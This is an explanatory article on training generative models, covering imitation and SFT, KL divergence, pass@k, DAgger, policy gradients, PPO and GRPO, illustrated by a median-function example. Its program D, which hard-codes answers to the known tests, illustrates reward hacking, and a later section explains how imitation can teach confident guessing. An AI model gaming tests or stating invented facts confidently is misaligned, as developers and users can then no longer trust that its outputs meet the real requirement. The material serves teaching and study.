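# Imitation, policy optimisation and reward specification in generative models

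## Generative models, demonstrations and scores

A generative model produces new outputs, such as text, images, molecules or robot movements, by sampling from a probability distribution. Developers have two main ways of shaping that distribution. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply example outputs and adjust the model to make similar outputs more probable. In policy optimisation, the usual form of reinforcement learning for these models, the model produces its own outputs, an external criterion gives each a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers now train most large language models with both methods.

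### A distribution over outputs

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the model's parameters. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a modern model has between a billion and a trillion of them. Training selects one setting. Anyone can then give the model a prompt and draw outputs from the distribution for that prompt.

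The definition does not specify how a model draws an output. A diffusion model, a common choice for images, starts from pure noise and makes the whole output slightly less noisy at each step. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they add one token at a time to the end of the text. A token is a unit of text, typically a word or part of one; *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the example of "un", "der" and "stand" as three tokens.

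At each step the model takes in the prompt and all the tokens up to that point, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One token goes onto the end and the step repeats. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output y. If the model gives "un" a probability of 0.2, then "der" 0.5, then "stand" 0.3, it produces "understand" with probability 0.03. These products shrink quickly as outputs get longer. If each token in a 200-token program has probability 0.99, the model produces that exact program only about 13% of the time.

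The software that runs the model can pick the most probable token at every step, which gives the same output each time, or draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes both methods. Training on scores depends on the random draw because it compares different outputs to the same prompt.

In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs y given a prompt x is called a policy, usually written π(y | x). The starting model, or reference model, is the model before the training stage under discussion. Developers often keep a frozen copy of it for comparison.

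### The median example

A small example is enough to work through the methods by hand. The prompt is a request for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, which is the middle number once the list is sorted. If the list has even length, the median is the average of the two middle numbers. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) includes a worked example with the list [1, 3, 2, 5], whose median is 2.5. The starting model has four possible outputs.

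| Output | What the program does | Probability | Answer for [1, 3, 2, 5] | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Returns the correct median of any non-empty list | 0.50 | 2.5 | Yes |
| B | Returns a single middle element, which is wrong for lists of even length | 0.40 | 3 | No |
| C | Does what A does and also handles empty lists | 0.09 | 2.5 | Yes |
| D | Returns stored answers to the known tests | 0.01 | 2.5 only if this list is among the tests | No |

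A program must return the correct median for every non-empty list. C also handles empty lists, which the prompt does not mention but some users would want. The "known tests" are a fixed set of lists with their correct answers, which the developers use to check programs.

The probabilities are invented. A real model spreads its probability over a vast number of programs that differ in variable names and layout, so no single program would come near 0.50. Computing a median is also not hard for current models. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) included a median task among its coding problems and counted no buggy programs for it.

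### Demonstrations and scores

A demonstration is an output for the model to copy, and a score is a number that rates one of the model's own outputs. For the median prompt, a demonstration might be program A as a human programmer wrote it, and a score of 0.8 might mean that the model's program passed four out of five tests.

Imitation and reinforcement learning train a model on different outputs. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares their objectives. Imitation takes prompts and responses from a fixed dataset and raises the likelihood of those responses. Reinforcement learning takes only the prompts from a dataset, samples responses from the model itself, and raises their average reward. Training on outputs sampled from the current model is called on-policy. These outputs change as the model changes and include its current mistakes,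 whereas the demonstrations stay the same.

Demonstrations and scores also omit different information. A demonstration of A identifies one good program but does not grade any others, so it does not distinguish B, which is right for half of all list lengths, from a program that does not run. A score grades only the program it belongs to and does not show what a better one would look like. If B scores 0.8, the model still has to sample A or C before either can receive a higher score.

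In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of examples in which a person searched the web, found the results inadequate, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The model learned to write tidy queries and confident answers, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. Verma concludes that the model had learned from these demonstrations what searching looks like, but not when a second search is worthwhile. This is one practitioner's account of one system, and better examples might have helped.

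The choice between demonstrations and scores often depends on which of them people can provide. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observe that demonstrations work fairly well where a person can easily show the behaviour, as in driving, but are limited to what people can do. Judging a behaviour is sometimes easier than performing it. For example, few people can do a backflip, but most can tell which of two backflips looks better.

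### The requirement, the reward and the examples

The requirement is what the people who want the output need from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward is the number that training assigns to an output and is designed to increase. The examples are the outputs that a model learns to copy in imitation. Training uses only the reward and the examples, so the requirement affects the model only through the numbers and examples that people provide.

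Rudner and Toner similarly distinguish an "ideal specification" from a "design specification". In their example, a designer wants a robot to move a mug from one place to another within a certain time and without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The robot is trained on this formula, which is a stand-in for what the designer wants.

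Examples can also miss the requirement. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of people it had hired. The company wanted strong candidates, but the data showed whom it had hired, and the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The tool rated documents rather than generating them, but a model that imitates past outputs can pick up their faults in the same way. In the median case, the examples would be a collection of programs from the internet, including some copies of B.

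Instructions usually leave much of a requirement unwritten. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* reproduces programs that strong code models wrote from instructions that didn't cover unusual cases. The programs handle ordinary inputs correctly but skip a rule about invalid ones. For example, a function that splits a list into pages never checks that the page number makes sense. The person who has to run the program would call that a mistake, even though the instructions alone give little reason to.

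For the median prompt, the requirement is a correct answer for every non-empty list. The reward might be the share of the known tests that a program passes, and the examples might be programs that people wrote earlier. Output D is designed to separate the reward from the requirement. Reward hacking means getting a high reward while failing the requirement. DeepMind (2020) called it specification gaming and described it as exploiting a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome.

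### The order of training

Training normally begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This usually takes 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but tends to continue a text where a user would want an answer. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, built by further training that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops.

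The model then learns to imitate a much smaller set of demonstrations, and reward-based training comes after that. Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced.

Verma gives two reasons for training with imitation before reward. The first is that a reward can only steer a model whose outputs differ in score. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a usable attempt at the task. When a search agent had a similar problem, a short round of imitation on a few hundred well-formed examples was enough to make some attempts pass and others fail. The second reason is that imitation is more efficient, because it draws a signal from every token of a demonstration, while a score requires the model to write a complete attempt first.

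Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage after pretraining. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as training on 100 to 500 billion tokens of selected mathematics, science and code, meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The guide cites an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, whose earlier training had contained less reasoning material.

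Two recipes from September 2026 show how closely practice follows the standard order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 100 billion of mid-training, an extension to longer texts, imitation, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts with imitation on 9 million samples and adds seven more stages. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction-following comes first, then training in tool use, then training on human preferences, which its developers reserve for open-ended quality that no program can check. The order is a convention, though, and developers sometimes repeat it. Verma points to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model whose developers used imitation, then reinforcement learning, then imitation of the model's own best outputs, then reinforcement learning again.

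### Measuring change and ability

Two measures recur in comparisons of these stages. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it for a trained model π and its starting model π₀, draw outputs from π, take for each the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under π than under π₀, and average:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

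The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a starting model has just two possible outputs, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves both to 0.5. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

With the two models in the opposite order, the answer is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. Lambert therefore remarks that the common phrase "KL distance" is loose, because a true distance is the same in both directions. If training removes the second output entirely, moving the probabilities to 1 and 0, KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 0.11, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) is infinite because the starting model sometimes produces an output that the trained model never produces.

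The other measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k (*Pass@K Policy Optimization*, 2025). A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@1 of 0.05, a pass@10 of 0.40 and a pass@100 of 0.99.

Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators estimate pass@k from a batch of n outputs, of which c turn out correct. The standard formula comes from Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2021 with the code model Codex. It is one minus the chance that k outputs picked from the batch are all wrong:

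pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct outputs out of 10, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The obvious shortcut, putting p = 0.2 into the earlier expression, gives 0.67. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirm that the shortcut is biased, and for any k above 1 the error is on the low side on average. The standard formula needs n to be at least k, and it needs the outputs to be independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to evaluations that take a single program and use the number of test cases as n, which measures something else.

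The choice of k in pass@k can change which of two models looks better. Suppose one model solves each problem on half of its attempts, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first reaches 0.999 and the second stays at 0.5.

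## Imitation: learning to reproduce the training data

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to imitate existing text and differ mainly in which text they use. In robotics, the same method is called behaviour cloning.

### The likelihood objective

For a prompt x and a demonstrated output y, the loss is −ln π(y | x). It is zero if the model is certain to produce y, and it grows without limit as the probability of y approaches zero. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. Since the probability of an output is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

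−ln π(y | x) = −ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

For "understand", with token probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the three terms are 1.61, 0.69 and 1.20, which add up to 3.51, or −ln 0.03. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that minimising this sum over a dataset amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the model that makes the whole dataset most probable.

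The loss also has a simple relation to KL divergence. Let p(y) be the distribution that the demonstrations come from, for one prompt. With enough demonstrations, the average loss approaches −Σ p(y) ln π(y), and

−Σ p(y) ln π(y) = KL(p ‖ π) − Σ p(y) ln p(y)

The last term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by lowering KL(p ‖ π), the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) derives the same result for distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Comparing the two models exactly would require the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning estimates the divergence from the tokens that the teacher sampled.

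Forward KL becomes infinite when the model assigns zero probability to anything in the data, so minimising it pushes the model to give some probability to everything its demonstrators did, including their mistakes.

Diffusion models also learn to imitate their training data, but with a different loss. The model receives a real image with a known amount of random noise added and is trained to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over images and noise levels. With suitable weights on the noise levels, this loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the images.

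### What the loss leaves out

Suppose the demonstrations for the median prompt contain programs A, B, C and D in the proportions given earlier: 50%, 40%, 9% and 1%. A perfect imitator writes them in the same proportions. Only A and C are correct, so it meets the requirement 59% of the time. Its average loss is 0.98, the lowest any model can reach on this data.

A model that writes A 80% of the time and B only 10%, with C and D unchanged, is correct 89% of the time, but its loss is 1.30. Further imitation would raise B back to 40%. The loss has no term for correctness, and a larger dataset with the same mixture of programs would not change the result.

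Every token in a program has the same weight. Programs A and B might share a function name, a comment and the line that sorts the list, and differ only in the few tokens that handle lists of even length. Those few tokens determine whether the program works, but each has the same weight as a token in the comment.

Researchers have tried many unequal weightings, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) review in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. Some methods train only on the tokens with the highest loss. ProFit does nearly the opposite and trains on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. SFTKey trains only on the final answer, not the written reasoning. According to the survey, part of the difficulty is that an improbable token may be either a hard reasoning step or noise, and its probability does not distinguish the two.

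### Errors that compound

During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's previous tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this as a "comfort zone" because however bad a prediction is, the next one starts from the correct text. In use, the model has to continue from its own output. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

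Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much it can cost. A learner copies an expert over T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert reaches, the learner departs from the expert's action with probability ε. Its expected total cost is then at most

expert's cost + T²ε

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and each mistake can lead the learner into situations the expert never entered. It has no training in those situations, so it may go wrong at every remaining step.

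Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which errors compound. If the learner errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous output, their formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps when it predicts from its own outputs, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

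They also prove a better bound for a learner whose error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself:

expert's cost + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

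Their algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is designed to achieve that better bound. The expert first performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions. Then the learner performs the task while the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. These examples are added to the dataset, the learner retrains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. Unlike plain imitation, DAgger therefore also trains the learner on situations it reached itself. In a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier imitation methods.

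The mismatch is measurable in current generative models. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) sums the divergence between a student model and its teacher over each of 1,000 held-out responses longer than 100 tokens. The total is larger when the student continues its own text than when it continues the reference text, and the gap widens with length. An image diffusion model trains on real images with noise added, but during generation it has to continue from its own unfinished images. *SOAR* (2026) has the model generate such intermediate images and trains it to correct them.

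A model's own errors can also worsen its later performance if they remain in its context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B could sustain a long task for longer when its context included only the most recent turns. The task did not depend on older turns, so removing them discarded no necessary information. Instructing models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

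### When compounding is avoidable

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with the logarithmic loss can avoid it. The older analysis counts wrong actions step by step, whereas the logarithmic loss controls how far the learner's distribution over whole outputs is from the expert's. If those distributions are close, any score between 0 and 1 for the whole output, such as whether a program works, has nearly the same average for both, whatever the length. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not widen the gap between learner and expert.

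This result assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues drop the assumption and find that errors compound again. They construct a case in which some available model stays close to the target at every length, but next-token training selects a different one whose error grows with length. They also prove that no loss that sums token-by-token terms can avoid this growth in general. One of their examples of a model that can't match its target is a small student learning from a large teacher, so distillation is likely to have this problem.

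The linear bound is harder to apply to text because an expert may be unable to recover from the model's earlier mistakes. A robot that drifts off the road can steer back, but most language models can only append tokens. For example, once a program meant to compute a median has returned the single middle element of an even-length list, an expert that took over at the next token could not correct the answer. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they also test a method that infers a reward from demonstrations, with and without the model's own samples in the training data. On grade-school mathematics, adding the samples barely improved accuracy but made the outputs considerably more varied.

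The objection is weaker for agents, which work over many turns and can reopen a file to undo a bad edit. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model start on a software bug and a stronger expert model take over at a random turn. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found and fixed it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public code, 7-billion-parameter students trained on the expert's part of such runs solved 14% more problems than those trained on runs the expert had done alone. For 32-billion-parameter students, the gain was 13%.

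*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) alternated student and teacher turns and gradually reduced the teacher's share. The students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the same benchmark. The best alternative, in which the student acts alone and the teacher rates its tokens, scored 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points lower. The linear bound predicts gains like these for tasks that allow recovery, but neither experiment varied how easily a mistake could be undone.

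### Whether an imitator can surpass its demonstrators

Suppose three programmers contribute equally to a dataset, and their programs are correct 80%, 60% and 37% of the time. A perfect imitator reproduces the mixture, so it is correct 59% of the time, the average of the three. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a model that matches its data exactly and generates by sampling from the resulting distribution cannot have a higher average reward than the best demonstrator. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given prompt. They note that without this assumption an imitator might do better. If each person answered only questions on their own subject, a model of all of them would cover more subjects than any one person.

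Changing how the model generates outputs can also break the limit. Sampling software has a setting called temperature (τ), which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A τ below 1 makes common outputs more common. Applied to whole programs at τ = 0.1, it raises A from 50% to 90% and reduces B from 40% to 10%. This works like a vote among the demonstrators, and it helps when each makes different mistakes, because the right answer then tends to be the most common one. If A had started at 40% and B at 50%, the same setting would have cut the share of correct programs to about 10%.

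Zhang and colleagues trained chess models of 50 million parameters on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include the players' ratings or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model was then rated through 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data, but the third did not exceed the players in its data.

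The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, which fits the idea that it removes occasional blunders. The third model plausibly failed because its players chose more similar moves, leaving less disagreement for a vote to settle. The researchers describe the effect as the removal of errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

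### Copying a stronger model

Another limit of imitation is that copying a much stronger model can improve how people rate a model's answers with little or no gain in ability. In 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT itself. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but the imitators showed little or no improvement over their base models on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving.

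Training on general ChatGPT conversations mostly taught the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 15%. Narrow imitation worked better, as training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the test raised the score from 20% to 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

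Later distillation has also trained students to predict the long chain of intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Yu and colleagues describe imitation of such chains as a crucial foundation for current reasoning ability, a far more favourable verdict than the one from 2023. Several studies in their survey find that students trained without the intermediate steps perform much worse or generalise poorly. Some studies favour longer chains, while another finds that accuracy rises and then falls as chains get longer, with the best length depending on the task and the student. One study found that paraphrases written by a language model could work better than manually constructed ones, even when the model's paraphrases contained errors.

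### Why imitation might teach a model to invent facts

Gudibande and colleagues also present an argument, credited to John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg, that copying a better-informed demonstrator trains a model to guess. Suppose the demonstrations answer questions about when obscure people were born. The writer knew or looked up each date, but the model can only narrow it down to 50 equally likely years. If the demonstrations always name a year, the loss is lowest when the model gives each of the 50 a probability of 2%, and any probability given to "I don't know" increases the loss. When a user asks a similar question, the model names one year in the confident style of its examples, without showing that it gave that year a probability of only 2%, and is wrong 98% of the time.

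By the same reasoning, imitation should also cause the opposite fault. If a demonstrator admits ignorance of something the model knows, the model learns to withhold it. To avoid both problems, the demonstrator would have to know what the model knows.

If this argument is right, we would expect both the fall on Natural Questions and the more authoritative tone. The fall is weak evidence, though, because Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training is just poor preparation for a short-answer test. A better-controlled experiment would train one copy of a model on facts it can already state correctly and another copy on facts it can't, in the same format, and compare how often each invents answers afterwards.

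Some methods in Yu and colleagues' survey train the model on its own correct answers instead of an expert's. This is meant to keep the training data close to what the model would normally write, but it should also reduce the number of training answers that the model could only guess at. Scoring the model's own answers can also penalise confident mistakes, provided that the grader does not penalise an admission of ignorance just as heavily.

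## Policy gradients: learning from scores on the model's own outputs

The policy gradient is the standard rule for turning each score on a model's own output into a change in the model's parameters. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

### From expected reward to a gradient

The quantity to increase is the expected reward J, the average reward over everything the model might write for a prompt x:

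J = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes as each parameter of the model rises. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that increases J. The parameters affect how probable an output is, but they don't affect what a given output scores, so only π changes with them:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) × ∇π(y | x)

This sum covers every possible output, which is far too many to list. Sampling cannot estimate it in this form either, because the terms are not weighted by how often the model produces each output. Calculus supplies the missing weight. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln π = ∇π / π, so ∇π = π × ∇ ln π, and therefore

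∇J = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Each term now includes the probability of its output, so ∇J is an average over the model's own outputs. To estimate it, developers sample a few outputs, multiply each reward by the gradient of that output's log probability, and take the mean. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the main current methods back to this formula.

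The reward enters the formula only as a number, so it does not have to be differentiable. Many useful scores are not differentiable. For example, a program either passes a test or fails it, so its score does not change gradually as the program changes. A policy gradient can still be computed when the test suite is a black box that returns only 0 or 1.

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used this property to train text generators directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text and are not differentiable. Training on the model's own text also removed exposure bias. On summarisation, translation and image captioning, the method beat several strong baselines when each model picked its most probable word at every step.

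### Two differences from imitation

The imitation gradient has almost the same form. It is the average of ∇ ln π(y | x) over outputs y from the demonstrations. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes DeepSeek's mathematics model, writes both kinds of training as a single formula in which the data source and the coefficient can vary.

Policy gradients differ from imitation in where the samples come from and how they are weighted. The current model generates the samples, rather than a demonstrator. Imitation gives every demonstration a coefficient of 1, so training raises the probability of all of them, including the bad ones. A policy gradient uses each sample's score as its coefficient, usually after subtracting an average. With the average subtracted, a sample that scores below it has a negative coefficient, and training lowers its probability.

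Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the comparison exact by rewriting imitation as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 if the model's output matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, and it is weighted by one over the model's probability of producing the demonstration. This weight compensates for how rarely the model would have produced that output itself. It is about 11 for a demonstration with a probability of 0.09, and a million for one with a probability of one in a million. Wu and colleagues blame these large weights for unstable training and poor generalisation, but the weights also allow a model to learn by imitation what it almost never does.

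### The gradient in the median example

Suppose a program for the median prompt gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the known tests and 0 otherwise. The tests include lists of even length, so A, C and D score 1 and B scores 0. The expected reward is 0.50 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.60.

Each output has a logit, a raw number that the model converts into a probability by exponentiating all the logits and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In a real language model the logits belong to tokens, but here each whole program can have one. For output i, the policy gradient then reduces to

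∂J / ∂(logit of i) = πᵢ × (rᵢ − J)

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward minus mean | Policy gradient on the logit | Imitation gradient from one demonstration of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.200 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.240 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.036 | +0.91 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | +0.40 | +0.004 | −0.01 |

A, C and D have the same reward, but the gradient for A's logit is fifty times as large as the gradient for D's because the model produces A fifty times as often. After one step that adds these gradients to the logits, A rises from 50% to 59%, B falls from 40% to 31%, and C rises from 9.0% to 9.1%. D falls from 1.00% to 0.98% despite its reward, because its logit increases much less than A's. A single demonstration of C, by contrast, gives C's logit a gradient 25 times as large as the policy gradient does.

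These exact gradients take every output into account, but in practice training uses only a sample. In a sample of eight programs from this model, C is missing 47% of the time and D 92% of the time, and training doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a missing output. A policy gradient therefore mostly strengthens successes that the model already produces fairly often. Here that slows the rise of the cheating program D, but it would equally slow the rise of a brilliant solution that was just as rare.

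The example leaves out the effect of shared parameters. In a real model, an update that makes A more likely also makes similar programs more likely, including some that were never sampled.

### Baselines and variance

An estimate from a handful of samples can be far from the true gradient. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes high variance as a well-known limitation of REINFORCE, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from every reward. Subtracting the same number from all rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

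Σ π(y | x) × b × ∇ ln π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which measures how far an output's reward is above or below what is usual for its prompt.

In the median example, the true gradient on A's logit is 0.20. An estimate from one sampled program with raw rewards has that average but a variance of 0.11. Subtracting a baseline of 0.60 keeps the average at 0.20 and reduces the variance to 0.02. Part of the reason is that B scores 0, so the model learns nothing from sampling it with raw rewards, whereas with the baseline B has an advantage of −0.60 and the update lowers its probability.

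The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the output being scored. A simple baseline is the average score of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that leaving out the output's own score keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

### PPO and the clipped ratio

Generating text is slow, so developers like to take several training steps on each batch of outputs. After the first step, however, the outputs come from a slightly outdated model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which handles this with a ratio for each token:

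ρ = π(token | context) / π_old(token | context)

Here π_old is the model that generated the batch. Multiplying the advantage A by ρ corrects for the difference between the two models, but on its own it would allow very large and destructive updates. PPO therefore maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model generated the batch. If its advantage is positive, the gradient raises its probability until it passes 0.12, then becomes zero. If its advantage is negative, the gradient lowers its probability until it falls below 0.08, then becomes zero. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. For example, if other updates have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage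 to 0.07, the unclipped gradient still raises it.

Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further, but updates for other tokens can still push it past the clipping range. Clipping also restricts rare tokens more in absolute terms. A token at 0.50 can rise by 0.10 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.001 can rise by only 0.0002. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning rare but important reasoning steps, and describes newer variants that clip the weight on each token but always keep its gradient.

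PPO normally gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this network is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation.

### GRPO and the group of eight

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs. The advantage of an output is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

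Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Every token in the output gets this same advantage. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipped ratio and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose the model writes eight programs for the median prompt and five pass. The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each passing program has an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484 = +0.77, and each failing one has −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. If only one of the eight had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, and each failure's would have been −0.38. GRPO thus gives a rare success more weight than a common one, provided that the group contains one.

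If all eight programs get the same score, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing about the task from that group, whether all eight passed or all eight failed. This happens to fewer than 2% of groups at a pass rate of 60%, but to 66% at a pass rate of 95% and 92% at a pass rate of 1%, so most of the computation used on prompts that are too easy or too hard is wasted.

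DeepSeek's researchers took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations and trained it further with GRPO on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 outputs per question. This further training raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

The two divisions in GRPO have side effects. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all outputs get the same score. Lambert cites a proposal to remove this division but points out that a hard problem the model solved once in the group would then count for less. GRPO also divides each output's loss by its number of tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. This can encourage the model to write longer answers when it is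 wrong.

### One score for thousands of tokens

A reasoning model may write 100,000 tokens before its answer, and the answer receives a single score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those tokens contributed to the score. GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit.

Comparing outputs helps identify which tokens affected the score. Suppose all eight programs in the median group have the same length and open with the same line. Each token in that line gets five pushes of +0.77 and three of −1.29, which cancel out. The tokens that handle lists of even length differ between passing and failing programs, so their pushes do not cancel. But few long outputs share more than their first few words, so sound steps in a failed attempt get the full penalty, and these errors take many more samples to average out.

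Other rewards can also outweigh the penalty for a single mistake. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query that reads from a table called "telefone" when the correct table is "phone". That one wrong name makes the query fail, but training spreads the penalty over the whole response. The paper proposes running the finished response through the model twice, with and without the information the checker uses, and concentrating the penalty on the tokens whose predictions change most.

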